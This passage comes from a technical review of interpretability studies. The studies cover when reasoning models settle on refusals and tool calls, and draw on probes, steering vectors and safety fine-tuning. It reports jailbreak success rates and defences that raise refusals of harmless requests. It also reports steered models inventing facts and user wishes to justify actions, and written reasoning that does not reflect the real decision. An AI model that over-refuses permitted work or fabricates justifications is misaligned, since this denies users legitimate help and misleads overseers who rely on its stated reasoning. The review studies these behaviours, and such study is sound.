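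So the start of the reasoning is a good place to intervene. But a change there can affect everything the model writes afterwards, so this doesn't show that the model normally makes its decision there. All eight prefixes used in the text interventions also mentioned safety. Without a neutral prefix for comparison, we can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of replacing "Okay".

Other evidence shows that the first token still carries information about the outcome. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the final-layer state at the first reasoning token in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. These figures hold within the harmful and harmless requests separately, so the probes weren't just telling the two groups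 apart. Predictions from the first word itself were near chance. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end of the prompt.

A second measure compared the distance between the average state for refusals and the average state for compliant replies with the variation within each group. This separation was high at the start of the reasoning, lower in the middle and high again at the end. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern, so its refusal strength can fall at the first token while differences between requests remain readable there.

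Ri and colleagues also tested how early the outcome becomes stable. They sampled eight pieces of reasoning per request, cut each at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length, and sampled eight final replies from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, the variation is

4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all the replies agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20 percent cut in every model. For comparison, a 95-to-5 split would give 0.19.

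These answers were forced, so their agreement doesn't establish that the model had committed to a decision. Further evidence comes from turning reasoning on and off, which left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of requests, depending on the model and type of request.

### What the safety measures achieve

Yin and colleagues used the late drop to choose training data. For each of 40,000 safety examples, they subtracted the final refusal score from the score at the plateau. They then fine-tuned the distilled models on the 700 examples with the largest difference, on the theory that these would best restore the lost refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies:

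| Training examples | JailbreakBench, Llama-8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen-7B | WildJailbreak, Llama-8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The small set achieved most of the improvement and lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most one percentage point. However, the comparison didn't include a set of 700 randomly chosen examples, so a small set chosen without the probe might have worked almost as well. The benchmarks also don't measure how often models refuse harmless requests.

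Yang and colleagues left the model's weights alone and trained a single new token, which they call SafeToken. It is a vector of 4,096 numbers for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 3,584 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They started from the vector for the word "Safety", optimised it on 1,000 examples, and inserted it after every prompt, where the first generated token would normally go. These are the percentages of harmful replies on three benchmarks, and of harmless requests refused on a fourth, XSTest:

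| Model | StrongReject | AdvBench | WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.3 → 2.2 | 35.0 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 23.2 | 5.2 → 11.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.2 → 4.8 | 50.3 → 2.5 | 52.7 → 24.9 | 13.2 → 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 39.8 → 16.4 | 1.6 → 11.2 |

The token nearly eliminated harmful replies to plain requests, but it worked less well against the disguised ones in WildJailbreak. The researchers suggest that disguised requests interfere with how models recognize harm, which the token doesn't repair. The token also substantially increased wrongful refusals, especially for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Effects on reasoning ability were mixed. R1-Distill-Llama-8B kept its score of 75.2 on a mathematics benchmark but fell from 69.9 to 66.0 on general knowledge.

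When Yang and colleagues trained a token for the front of the prompt instead, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave harmful replies to 41.9 percent of StrongReject requests, slightly more than with no token. They take this as evidence that the start of the reasoning is critical. But a token at the end can attend to the request and one at the front can't, so any position after the request might work equally well. Placing the token between the request and the template, or a few sentences into the reasoning, would test this.

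Ri and colleagues found the same trade-off between harmful replies and refusals of harmless requests in nine other defences, none of which consistently reduced both. One defence adds a short safety sentence at the start of the reasoning, like the prefixes above. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, it reduced compliance with harmful requests from 70.6 to 30.7 percent but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.2 to 49.1 percent.

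### Whether the three results conflict

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the measurements are kept apart:

| Experiment | What it measures | Critical point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence-by-sentence resampling | Commitment | The opening sentence for some requests in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, more gradual in GPT-OSS-20B |
| Yin and colleagues | Decodability | The template that closes the reasoning |
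| Yang and colleagues | Refusal strength, and sensitivity to intervention | The first generated token |

The text of the reasoning can determine whether a model refuses before the model computes that decision. For example, the opening sentence may lead almost every continuation towards compliance, even though the model still represents the request as harmful throughout the reasoning. The model may produce the states that favour a compliant reply only when it reaches the closing template. Resampling can't detect a decision made there, because the template's tokens are always the same, so the resampling result would be consistent with the late drop.

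The early probe results are also compatible with the resampling results. Ri and colleagues predicted which requests a model would refuse, whereas the resampling experiment compared runs of the same request, selecting requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes accepted. Before the model generates anything, its states are identical in every run of the same prompt, so any difference in how two runs end must come from the sampled text.

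Yin's and Yang's interpretations are harder to reconcile. In the same two distilled models, one refusal score rises to a plateau during the reasoning, while the other has already collapsed at the first reasoning token. Both curves can be accurate, since the scores come from different layers and training examples, but they can't both show how strongly the model intends to refuse. The plateau may mostly reflect harmfulness, and the early collapse the word "Okay".

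### An experiment on one shared model

R1-Distill-Llama-8B would be a natural choice for a direct comparison, since all three groups studied it. The requests should include harmful and harmless ones that the model refuses, harmful and harmless ones that it accepts, and some where the outcome varies between runs. At the final prompt position, the first generated token, the end of each sentence and each token of the closing template, researchers would need four measurements:

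1. The share of refusals when the model continues its reasoning freely from that point.
2. The share of refusals when it has to answer immediately.
3. The accuracy of two probes trained at that position, one for harmfulness and one for the eventual outcome among harmful requests only.
4. The change in the reply when a state from a run with the opposite outcome replaces the state there, with the written reasoning held fixed.

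For the closing template, the immediate answer has to begin after the remaining template tokens. The first two measurements should agree because there is no reasoning left to sample.

If the opening sentence usually settles the outcome, free continuations from that point on should reach the same outcome as one another for most requests, including those not selected for their varied outcomes. If late suppression is the main cause of harmful replies, the outcome probe should give similar scores for the harmful requests the model accepts and those it refuses until the closing template. Replacing the states at the template should then restore refusals without changing the reasoning.

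The fourth measurement is also the most important one for testing Yang and colleagues' account, because their interventions at the first token let the model write different reasoning afterwards. If replacing the model's state at that token still changes the reply when the later reasoning is held fixed, the first token affects the decision directly. Otherwise, it affects the decision only through the text that follows.

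## Deciding whether to call a tool

A language model that works as an agent can search the web, run code or write files by calling tools. To call one, it writes a request in a fixed format, which the surrounding software detects and carries out. In Qwen3 models, every tool call starts with a special marker. When such a model answers without written reasoning, its first token is either that marker or the start of an ordinary reply, so it has to choose between them by the final prompt position. A chat model likewise has to choose by that position whether to open with a refusal. Models that reason first write the tool call only after the reasoning.

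An agent's prompt is harder to study than a plain request because the role instructions, tool descriptions and format rules around the task often run to hundreds of tokens, and any part of them could influence whether the model calls a tool.

### One verb that changes the first token

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found that changing one word in a prompt can change whether a model calls a tool. They switched off Qwen3-8B's written reasoning and gave it a programming task and one tool, which writes files. The model called the tool when the request began "Write the function body in solve.py", but replied in ordinary text when they replaced "Write" with "Discuss" and changed nothing else.

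The researchers used five execution verbs (add, build, complete, save and write) and five analysis verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review and study). They built 500 pairs of prompts, using 300 to work out the mechanism and holding back 200 for testing. They kept only pairs in which the verb changed the first token. This gave them the nearly identical prompts with opposite outcomes that activation patching needs, but it also means the data can't show how often a single verb matters in ordinary use.

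### From the verb to the final prompt position

For each held-out pair, the researchers copied one state at a time from the execution prompt into the analysis prompt. In the lowest layers, the effect came from copying the state at the verb, as expected, since this amounts to changing the word. In higher layers, the effect moved to the final prompt position. Copying the state there at the input to layer 24 (of 36, counting from 0) made the model call the tool on every analysis prompt.

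This comparison covered only the two positions, so it can't show whether the signal passes through the end of the request or the template tokens, as the judgement of harm seems to do before a refusal.

Gong and colleagues then reduced the difference at the final prompt position to one steering vector:

tool-call vector = average over 300 pairs of (state on the execution prompt − state on the analysis prompt)

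Adding this vector at layer 24 raised the share of held-out analysis prompts that led to a tool call from 0 to 100 percent. Subtracting it lowered the share for execution prompts from 100 to 0 percent. The marker's average logit normally differs by 7.17 between the two kinds of prompt. Adding the vector raised the logit by 7.39 and subtracting it lowered it by 7.48, so this one vector accounts for essentially the whole difference.

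How well the interventions work depends somewhat on the layer. At layer 22, adding a vector computed for that layer induced calls on 82.0 percent of analysis prompts, and 45.7 percent of execution prompts still led to calls after subtracting it. Layer 24 was the earliest tested layer where both interventions worked every time. Adding a random vector of the same length at layer 24 also induced calls on 18.7 percent of analysis prompts, but on almost none at the neighbouring layers, so a small part of the effect at layer 24 may not depend on the vector's exact direction.

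At the final prompt position, a probe could distinguish the two kinds of verb from layer 1 onwards. But the states barely differed along the tool-call vector in the first fifteen layers, and the difference rose sharply only in layers 20 to 23. The logit lens showed a clear difference in the marker's logit only from layer 27. A probe can therefore decode the wording of the request at this position about twenty layers before the model has turned it into a state that controls the call.

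### What the scaffold contributes

To find out what the rest of the prompt does, Gong and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold and measured the average probability that the first token was the marker. They compared analysis requests with neutral ones, which used verbs such as "consider", "handle" and "process":

| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role instructions, tool description and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
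| Tool description removed | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Tool description replaced by neutral text of the same length | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Format template removed | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

When the scaffold contained only the format template, which tells the model how to write a tool call, the model tried to call a tool almost every time, even on analysis requests and even though the prompt described no tool. The tool description makes the model sensitive to the wording of the request. Some of its effect comes from its length, since neutral text of the same length also reduced tool calls on analysis requests.

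The near-zero figures without the format template may miss some attempts to call the tool. The template contains the marker and the instruction to use it. The experiment counts only the marker, so an attempt in another format would count as an ordinary reply.

Whether the model calls a tool also depends on whether it has a task. With the full scaffold, it never called a tool in response to an empty message, a greeting or an unrelated question. In a set of 300 tasks, it called a tool 32.3 percent of the time when given the task text alone, 86.7 percent with a neutral verb added, and 100 percent with an execution verb.

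The effect of a verb depends on which tool is available. "Review" led to a call in 4 percent of requests when the tool wrote files, but in 100 percent when the tool submitted reviews. With the same change, the call rate for "write" fell from 100 to 34 percent. The labels "execution" and "analysis" therefore describe how a verb relates to this tool, and the model must combine information from the scaffold and the request to decide whether to call it.

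### How analysis verbs suppress the call

Gong and colleagues argue that the scaffold already gives the model a tendency to call the tool, and that "discuss" suppresses this tendency, rather than "write" producing a signal to call.

Their evidence comes mainly from layers 20 to 23, where feed-forward networks account for 77.7 percent of the growth along the tool-call vector and attention accounts for the rest. The researchers analysed these networks with transcoders, which approximate a network's output as a sum of many features, each with its own direction and strength. Features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two kinds of prompt as features more active on execution prompts. Many of the labelled features pushed against the tool-call vector, and one feature in layer 23 was associated with words such as "none" and "nothing".

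Switching off five of the strongest suppressing features, out of 655,360 in these layers, raised the rate of tool calls on analysis prompts from 3.0 to 25.5 percent. When five random suppressing features were switched off instead, the rate was 2.5 percent.

Another experiment suggests that the model calls the tool by default unless its state is close to the analysis end of the tool-call vector. The researchers swapped the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 20 to 23 between paired prompts. The swap moved the states for execution prompts about three quarters of the way along the vector towards those for analysis prompts, but the model still called the tool 93.0 percent of the time. Moving the states for analysis prompts about as far in the other direction raised their call rate from 3.0 to 95.0 percent.

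How much of this counts as suppression depends on the baseline. Compared with neutral requests, execution verbs raise the call rate a little and analysis verbs lower it a lot. Compared with the task text alone, which leads to a call only 32.3 percent of the time, execution verbs raise the rate more than analysis verbs lower it. Some of the neutral verbs, such as "handle" and "process", could be read as instructions to act. About a third of the measured feature contributions came from features more active on execution prompts, so suppression explains most but not all of the contrast between the two kinds of verbs.

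After layer 24, the final prompt position still uses information from the scaffold. Three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 attended more to the format template and less to the role instructions when the request used an execution verb. Adding the tool-call vector to an analysis prompt restored these heads' contribution to the marker almost completely. In layer 34, one feature that responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions also helps produce the marker. Setting this feature to its value from the execution prompt led to calls on 37.0 percent of analysis prompts, compared with 6.5 percent when a control feature was set instead.

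One state controls the choice, but no small circuit seems to compute it. When the researchers kept the model's 100,000 most important connections, they recovered only 0.81 of the difference between the two prompts.

### The same vector in long conversations

The vector worked for verbs other than "write" and "discuss". Gong and colleagues applied it to web searches, database queries and emails, with new tools and verbs. After they rescaled it to match the size of the difference in each new domain, it induced and suppressed calls in 100 percent of cases. It also suppressed 93.1 percent of calls on requests with no instruction to act, such as questions beginning "Is it true that".

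The researchers ran a harder test on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent calls tools over many turns. They used telecom conversations of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, with 16 to 43 available tools and a history of earlier messages and calls. At the next point where Qwen3-8B would either call a tool or reply in text, they added or subtracted the original vector without rescaling it. Subtracting it suppressed 36.7 percent of the calls, and adding it induced calls on 70.0 percent of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Both figures were 100 percent in the original setting. A random vector of the same length suppressed 1.5 percent of the calls and induced calls on 0.0 percent of the text turns.

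They repeated the experiments in six other models, each with its own vector and its own layer. Mistral and Granite had retail conversations instead of telecom ones:

| Model | Layer patched | Calls restored by patching the whole state (%) | Calls suppressed in conversations (%) | Calls induced in conversations (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 36 | 100.0 | 61.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 70.0 |
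| Qwen3-14B | 34 of 40 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31 of 32 | 99.0 | 88.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31 of 32 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 25 of 40 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 92.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 35 of 40 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 45.0 |

The patching results are weaker evidence for the two Qwen3.5 models than for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. Layer 31 is the last layer in the Qwen3.5 models, and patching the whole state there at the final prompt position would restore almost any decision. In Qwen3-8B and Mistral, many layers remain after the patch. The relative contributions of features are more informative across models, because features more active on analysis prompts contributed more in all seven, by a factor of 1.30 to 3.26.

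### What the drop does and does not show

The vector clearly influences the choice in long conversations too, since random vectors had almost no effect in Qwen3-8B. But subtracting it left nearly two thirds of the calls in place, so it doesn't control the choice there as it did in the coding prompts.

Length may not be the cause of the drop, because the conversations also differ from the coding prompts in topic, number of tools and history of earlier calls. In addition, a filter kept only the coding pairs in which one word flipped the choice, but the conversations had no such filter. If a customer asks for a detail that only a tool can provide, the model may prefer a call so strongly that no small change would reverse it.

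The vector may also have been too small to suppress more of the calls. Gong and colleagues rescaled it for web searches, database queries and emails but not for the conversations, where subtracting it lowered the marker's logit by 5.55, compared with 7.48 in the coding prompts. In Granite, making the vector 50 percent larger raised suppression from 35.5 to 88.5 percent on requests without an instruction to act.

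However, a weaker effect on the marker's logit can't explain the failures to induce calls. Adding the vector raised that logit by 19.42 on average, more than twice the increase in the coding prompts, yet 30 percent of the replies still didn't become calls. The change of topic can't fully explain the failures either, because the researchers had computed Qwen3.5-4B's vector from telecom conversations, and it still induced calls on only 7.5 percent of turns.

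Patching whole states in the conversations would help explain the drop. If patching in a state from a turn with a call nearly always restored the call, the choice would still pass through that position and layer, and the vector would capture too little of it. Sorting the results by conversation length would help isolate the effect of length.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, found a similar drop for the choice of tool. For each tool, they averaged the states at the final prompt position over a few example requests. They then added the difference between two tools' averages to switch the model from one tool to the other. With a made-up list of 15 tools, this worked for 56 to 78 percent of pairs in eight models. In stored multi-turn conversations, it worked in 31 to 43 percent of trials in the three models tested.

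Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that the number of earlier steps matters little. At the fourth tool call or later, the success rates were 29 to 40 percent, only slightly below the overall rates. But these results are only roughly comparable with those of Gong and colleagues. Wu and colleagues steered at the last layer, where the vector mostly raises the score of the first token in the tool's name. Also, GPT-4o had written the stored conversations, so the models were continuing another model's work.

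### Whether the model needs a tool

A model can call a tool it doesn't need or fail to call one it needs. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the need for a tool can be detected in a model's internal states before it answers. They built 15 kinds of task at three levels of difficulty. The arithmetic ranged from 20 + 20 to calculations in the trillions, and the factual questions ranged from the capital of France to details of invented entities. They first made each of six Qwen3 and Llama models answer without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool for that model if it failed.

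A probe trained for each model on the combined states of all layers at the last prompt token reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Probes on a single middle or last layer reached 0.83 to 0.93.

Such a probe could just detect how hard a task looks. The full probes still scored at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty, so they did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. But they could still have learned to recognize kinds of task that the model usually fails. When the researchers applied one model's probe to six sets of ordinary search questions without retraining it, the AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.80. They acknowledge that they haven't shown the signal to be independent of surface cues.

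On a benchmark of tool calls, Wu and colleagues could usually tell which tool a request needed by probing a model's state, but a small text encoder given only the request did about as well. A probe's success may therefore reflect the content of the request more than the model's own decision.

Whether the models called a tool often didn't depend on whether they needed one. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of them without a tool. This fits the strong tendency to call tools that Gong and colleagues traced to the scaffold. Telling a model to use tools sparingly wasn't a good solution, because it also cut calls that the model needed. In Qwen3-4B, this instruction reduced calls from 2,118 to 484 and lowered accuracy by 18.5 percentage points.

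Sun and colleagues instead used the probe to choose the opening sentence of the reply. If the probe indicated no need for a tool, the reply began "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it began by stating that the model needed one. Qwen3-4B then made 38 percent fewer calls and lost 0.7 points of accuracy. Across the six models, calls also fell by an average of 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 points, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points. These results show that an operator can use the signal to reduce tool calls, but not that the model itself uses it when deciding whether to make one.

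### A gap between knowing and doing

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, separately studied whether a model needs a tool and whether it calls one, and did so at more positions. They gave four Qwen3 and Llama models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. They counted a tool as necessary for a model on a given question if the model answered incorrectly at least once in ten attempts without the tool.

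By this standard, the models made the wrong choice on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2 percent of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to use it when necessary on 39.0 percent, so a strong default towards calling the tool can't explain every model's mistakes.

The researchers trained one set of probes to predict whether the tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call it, using the last 20 token positions and every layer. They scored the probes by a correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

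At most positions and layers in nearly every model, the action probe could predict whether the model would call a tool, with scores of at least 0.4. The need probe, which predicted whether the model needed a tool, did similarly well on arithmetic in the middle and late layers. It did much worse on factual questions, where difficulty is harder to see from the wording. In a further test on the last five positions of Llama-3.1-70B, the action probe scored at least 0.4 at 90.25 percent of position-layer combinations for factual questions, compared with 39.50 percent for the need probe.

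The action signal can be widespread even if only one state controls the call, because a decodable state need not be causally effective. Cheng and colleagues tested for a causal effect by steering two of the models along the direction that their action probe had learned. This corrected at least 94.5 percent of the wrong choices the models had made on arithmetic problems. They had no such test for need, because no output directly shows what a model represents about its own limits.

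In the late layers of the last token, the directions for need and action were nearly perpendicular. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a knowing-doing gap, in which the model represents the need for a tool but fails to turn it into a call. But some of this separation would follow from behaviour alone, because probes trained on the two labels are unlikely to learn the same direction if a model's calls have little to do with its need for tools. The arithmetic results for the two Qwen models are more informative, because the directions were partly aligned at earlier points and the alignment disappeared in the late layers of the last token.

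To locate the errors, the researchers treated the need probe's output as the model's own assessment. By this measure, most wrong choices occurred between the assessment and the action, including many where the probe was very confident. This result depends heavily on what the probe represents. The researchers trained it to match the true need, so when the probe is correct, any wrong choice is automatically counted as happening after the assessment. A probe that learned to recognize long calculations would produce the same pattern, even if the model had no representation of whether it could solve them.

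The information can still improve the model's choices. When Cheng and colleagues forced Qwen3-8B to call or not call a tool according to the need probe, the rate of wrong choices on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.58 to 9.42 percent. On factual questions, where need was harder to decode, it fell from 30.49 to 19.92 percent.

These probes read single requests, while an agent must decide repeatedly whether to call a tool. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on multi-step agent records for GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the states over the last 32 tokens before each action, which should make the probes depend less on any one token. Their labels came from the correct next action in the dataset, so the probes predict when an agent should call a tool, not necessarily when the model will. They also removed the features the probes relied on most, but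 measured only how the probes' predictions changed. They left testing for effects on the model's own calls to future work.

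## Decisions that form before the written reasoning

Gong and colleagues switched off Qwen3-8B's written reasoning, so the model had to choose between a tool call and an ordinary reply by the final prompt position. With reasoning switched on, a model can write hundreds of tokens before it has to choose. It may use those tokens to make the decision, or it may have already decided and use them mostly to justify its choice. Probes can often predict the choice before the first reasoning token, but this doesn't show that the model has already made it, because a choice can be predictable from the prompt alone.

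### Reading the tool decision early

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In When2Call, the right action may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the available tools can't help. The other benchmark combines simple tasks that need a tool with requests that no available tool fits, both taken from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

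The researchers recorded each model's reasoning and whether it then called a tool. They trained a separate probe for each token position and sampled layer to predict whether the model would call a tool. The positions were the final one in the prompt, several in the reasoning and the first one after the reasoning.

At the final prompt position, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three of them. The scores dipped about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same dip and recovery, but its early predictions matched the final ones less often.

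Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the reasoning. It could also come from which token the probe reads. The final prompt position holds the same template token in every example, while the token 5 percent into the reasoning might be "the" in one example and "function" in another. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that probes on single tokens were near chance at predicting a model's answer from arbitrary points in long reasoning. Attention probes, which learn how to weight and combine the states at all tokens so far, worked well. The tool decision may therefore still be readable from other tokens during the dip.

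The 80 percent agreement is also consistent with the reasoning affecting some decisions. Probes at the end of the reasoning predict the actual choice almost perfectly, so the early prediction must be wrong in up to a fifth of cases. In those cases, either the early probe decoded the model's state incorrectly or the model changed its decision during the reasoning.

### Predictable from the prompt

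A probe might do well just by picking up cues in the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats two simpler predictors. One always predicts the most common outcome, and the other is a classifier that uses only the prompt's text.

Esakkiraja and colleagues' main results don't include a text-only classifier as a baseline, although their benchmark prompts contain cues that one could use. When2Call prompts can come with an empty list of tools, so the model has nothing to call. In the BFCL set, the requests that need a tool and those that don't come from different parts of the benchmark, so a classifier could also use differences in style. For the choice of tool, Wu and colleagues found that the text alone was about as predictive as most models' internal states.

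Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, did make this comparison, for a different decision. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. They tested the original model with reasoning, and a version fine-tuned to give its decision directly:

| Model and position | Probe on internal states (AUROC) | Text-only classifier (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, before reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
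| Original model, after reasoning | 0.976 | – |
| Fine-tuned model, before its direct answer | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the original model reasoned, its states predicted the decision only slightly better than the text did, a difference within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model shows that the probe could detect an early decision when there was one. The score of 0.976 after reasoning is harder to interpret because the model had already written its explanation by then, and the score may reflect that text.

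Deciding when to speak may be harder than deciding when to use a tool, so this result doesn't show that models also make tool decisions during the reasoning. Without reasoning, the original Qwen3-8B chose to speak in almost every case, so there was no useful early decision for a probe to find.

Even without a text-only comparison, an accurate early probe can show that the choice is already committed when the prompt ends. The state at the final prompt position depends only on the prompt. If a probe predicts the choice almost perfectly from that state, the same prompt must nearly always lead to the same choice, whatever reasoning the model samples.

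But the model may still need the reasoning to reach that choice. Suppose a model reliably solves 47 × 86 by writing out the steps. The prompt determines the answer, but the model hasn't computed it when the prompt ends. A probe would struggle to read the product at that point, but it could predict a choice between two actions from cues that only correlate with one of them. Ri and colleagues point out that being able to read a refusal early isn't in itself a sign of failed reasoning, because some requests are unambiguous.

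### Steering the choice and the reasons

To test whether the early signal affects the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector at the final prompt position from examples that ended with and without a tool call. They then tried to reverse the model's choice on 100 held-out examples for each direction, model and benchmark. Their summary gives a range of 7 to 79 percent for the share of choices that flipped. These are the percentages at the strongest setting:

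| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed, with reasoning | Calls suppressed, without reasoning | Calls induced, with reasoning | Calls induced, without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 18 | 62 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 20 | 53 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | – | 21 | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | – | 79 | – |

The GLM experiment on BFCL used a larger multiple of the vector because the model's states were much larger there. Vectors of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices, so general disruption of the model doesn't explain the flips.

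However, the researchers computed the vector at a single position but applied it throughout the prompt and the generated text. The vector could have affected the choice by changing the reasoning as the model wrote it, or by acting directly on the first token after the reasoning, where the model makes its choice. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the choice, but not that the state at the final prompt position does. Gong and colleagues' tool-call vector gives better evidence about that position, but only for a model that doesn't reason first.

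Reasoning also seems to contribute to the flips. In three of the four comparisons, the vector flipped Qwen3-4B's choice at least roughly twice as often with reasoning on as with it off. This may be because the vector acted on many more tokens, or because the steered text reinforced the new choice. Switching off reasoning also changes the prompt's format, so the comparison isn't perfect.

When steering changed a model's decision, its written reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model writes that it can't play songs. When steered towards calling the tool, it again writes that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then writes that the right action is to set the volume to 100.

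Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models compare each steered response with the original and assign the change to one of six categories. The two judges chose the same category in 62 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the setting, compared with about 17 percent for random choices. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they chose the same category for 58 flips towards a tool call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented facts, default values or user wishes, and in the other five it dismissed a constraint it had acknowledged.

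Suppressing calls instead led mainly to longer and more hesitant reasoning in 18 of the 27 flips on which the judges agreed for the same model and benchmark. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model wrote nearly three times as much reasoning, including doubts about whether the tool also needed the name of the state. It then asked for more information instead of calling the tool. The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have influenced their labels.

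Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret these cases as rationalisation, in which steering changes the decision and the model then generates reasons for it. But steering could also produce much the same text by changing the reasoning first, so that the false premise leads to the call.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on yes-or-no questions and found cases that help distinguish these explanations. Sometimes a steered model invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Other times it stated true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, so the written premises can't explain the changed answer.

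Cox and colleagues also added their steering vector at every token after the prompt, including the answer itself. They acknowledge that some of the effect may come from pushing the model directly towards an answer token, and propose testing this by switching the vector off before the answer. In the one reasoning model they tried, steering seldom changed the answer.

### When the reasoning changes the answer

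How early a probe can predict a model's answer depends on how much the model needs to reason. Cox and colleagues trained probes to predict the answer from activations at the last token before the reasoning. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.988 in every model on questions about anachronisms, but ranged from 0.688 to 0.878 on logical deduction. Reasoning also generally helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 percent.

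Even when early probes predict a model's answer almost perfectly, the reasoning text can still change that answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 percent of its correct answers flipped in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake implying the opposite answer, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task flipped in every model.

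Written reasoning can also control an action. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model that writes its reasoning before choosing an action. Its navigation score fell from 72.14 to 11.84 percent when the reasoning was incorrect but the camera images were the same. Performance improved when they instead trained models to choose the action first and explain it afterwards. A model can therefore depend heavily on its written reasoning even when it could do better without it.

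Both substitution experiments used text that the models might never write themselves. They show that the models respond to the reasoning in their context, but not how often the models' own reasoning changes their answers.

Boppana and colleagues studied natural reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At successive points, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

- An attention probe used the internal states so far.
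- The researchers cut the reasoning and made the model answer immediately.
- A second language model read the reasoning so far and reported whether it indicated an answer.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the first two methods were accurate from the start, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

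The researchers also compared how quickly the probe and the text monitor improved over the reasoning. A slope difference near 0 means the answer became clearer in the text and in the internal states at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the rates differed noticeably even on GPQA-Diamond, which has harder questions. In smaller models distilled from R1, MMLU answers were less readable at the start, which suggests the need for reasoning depends on the model as well as the question.

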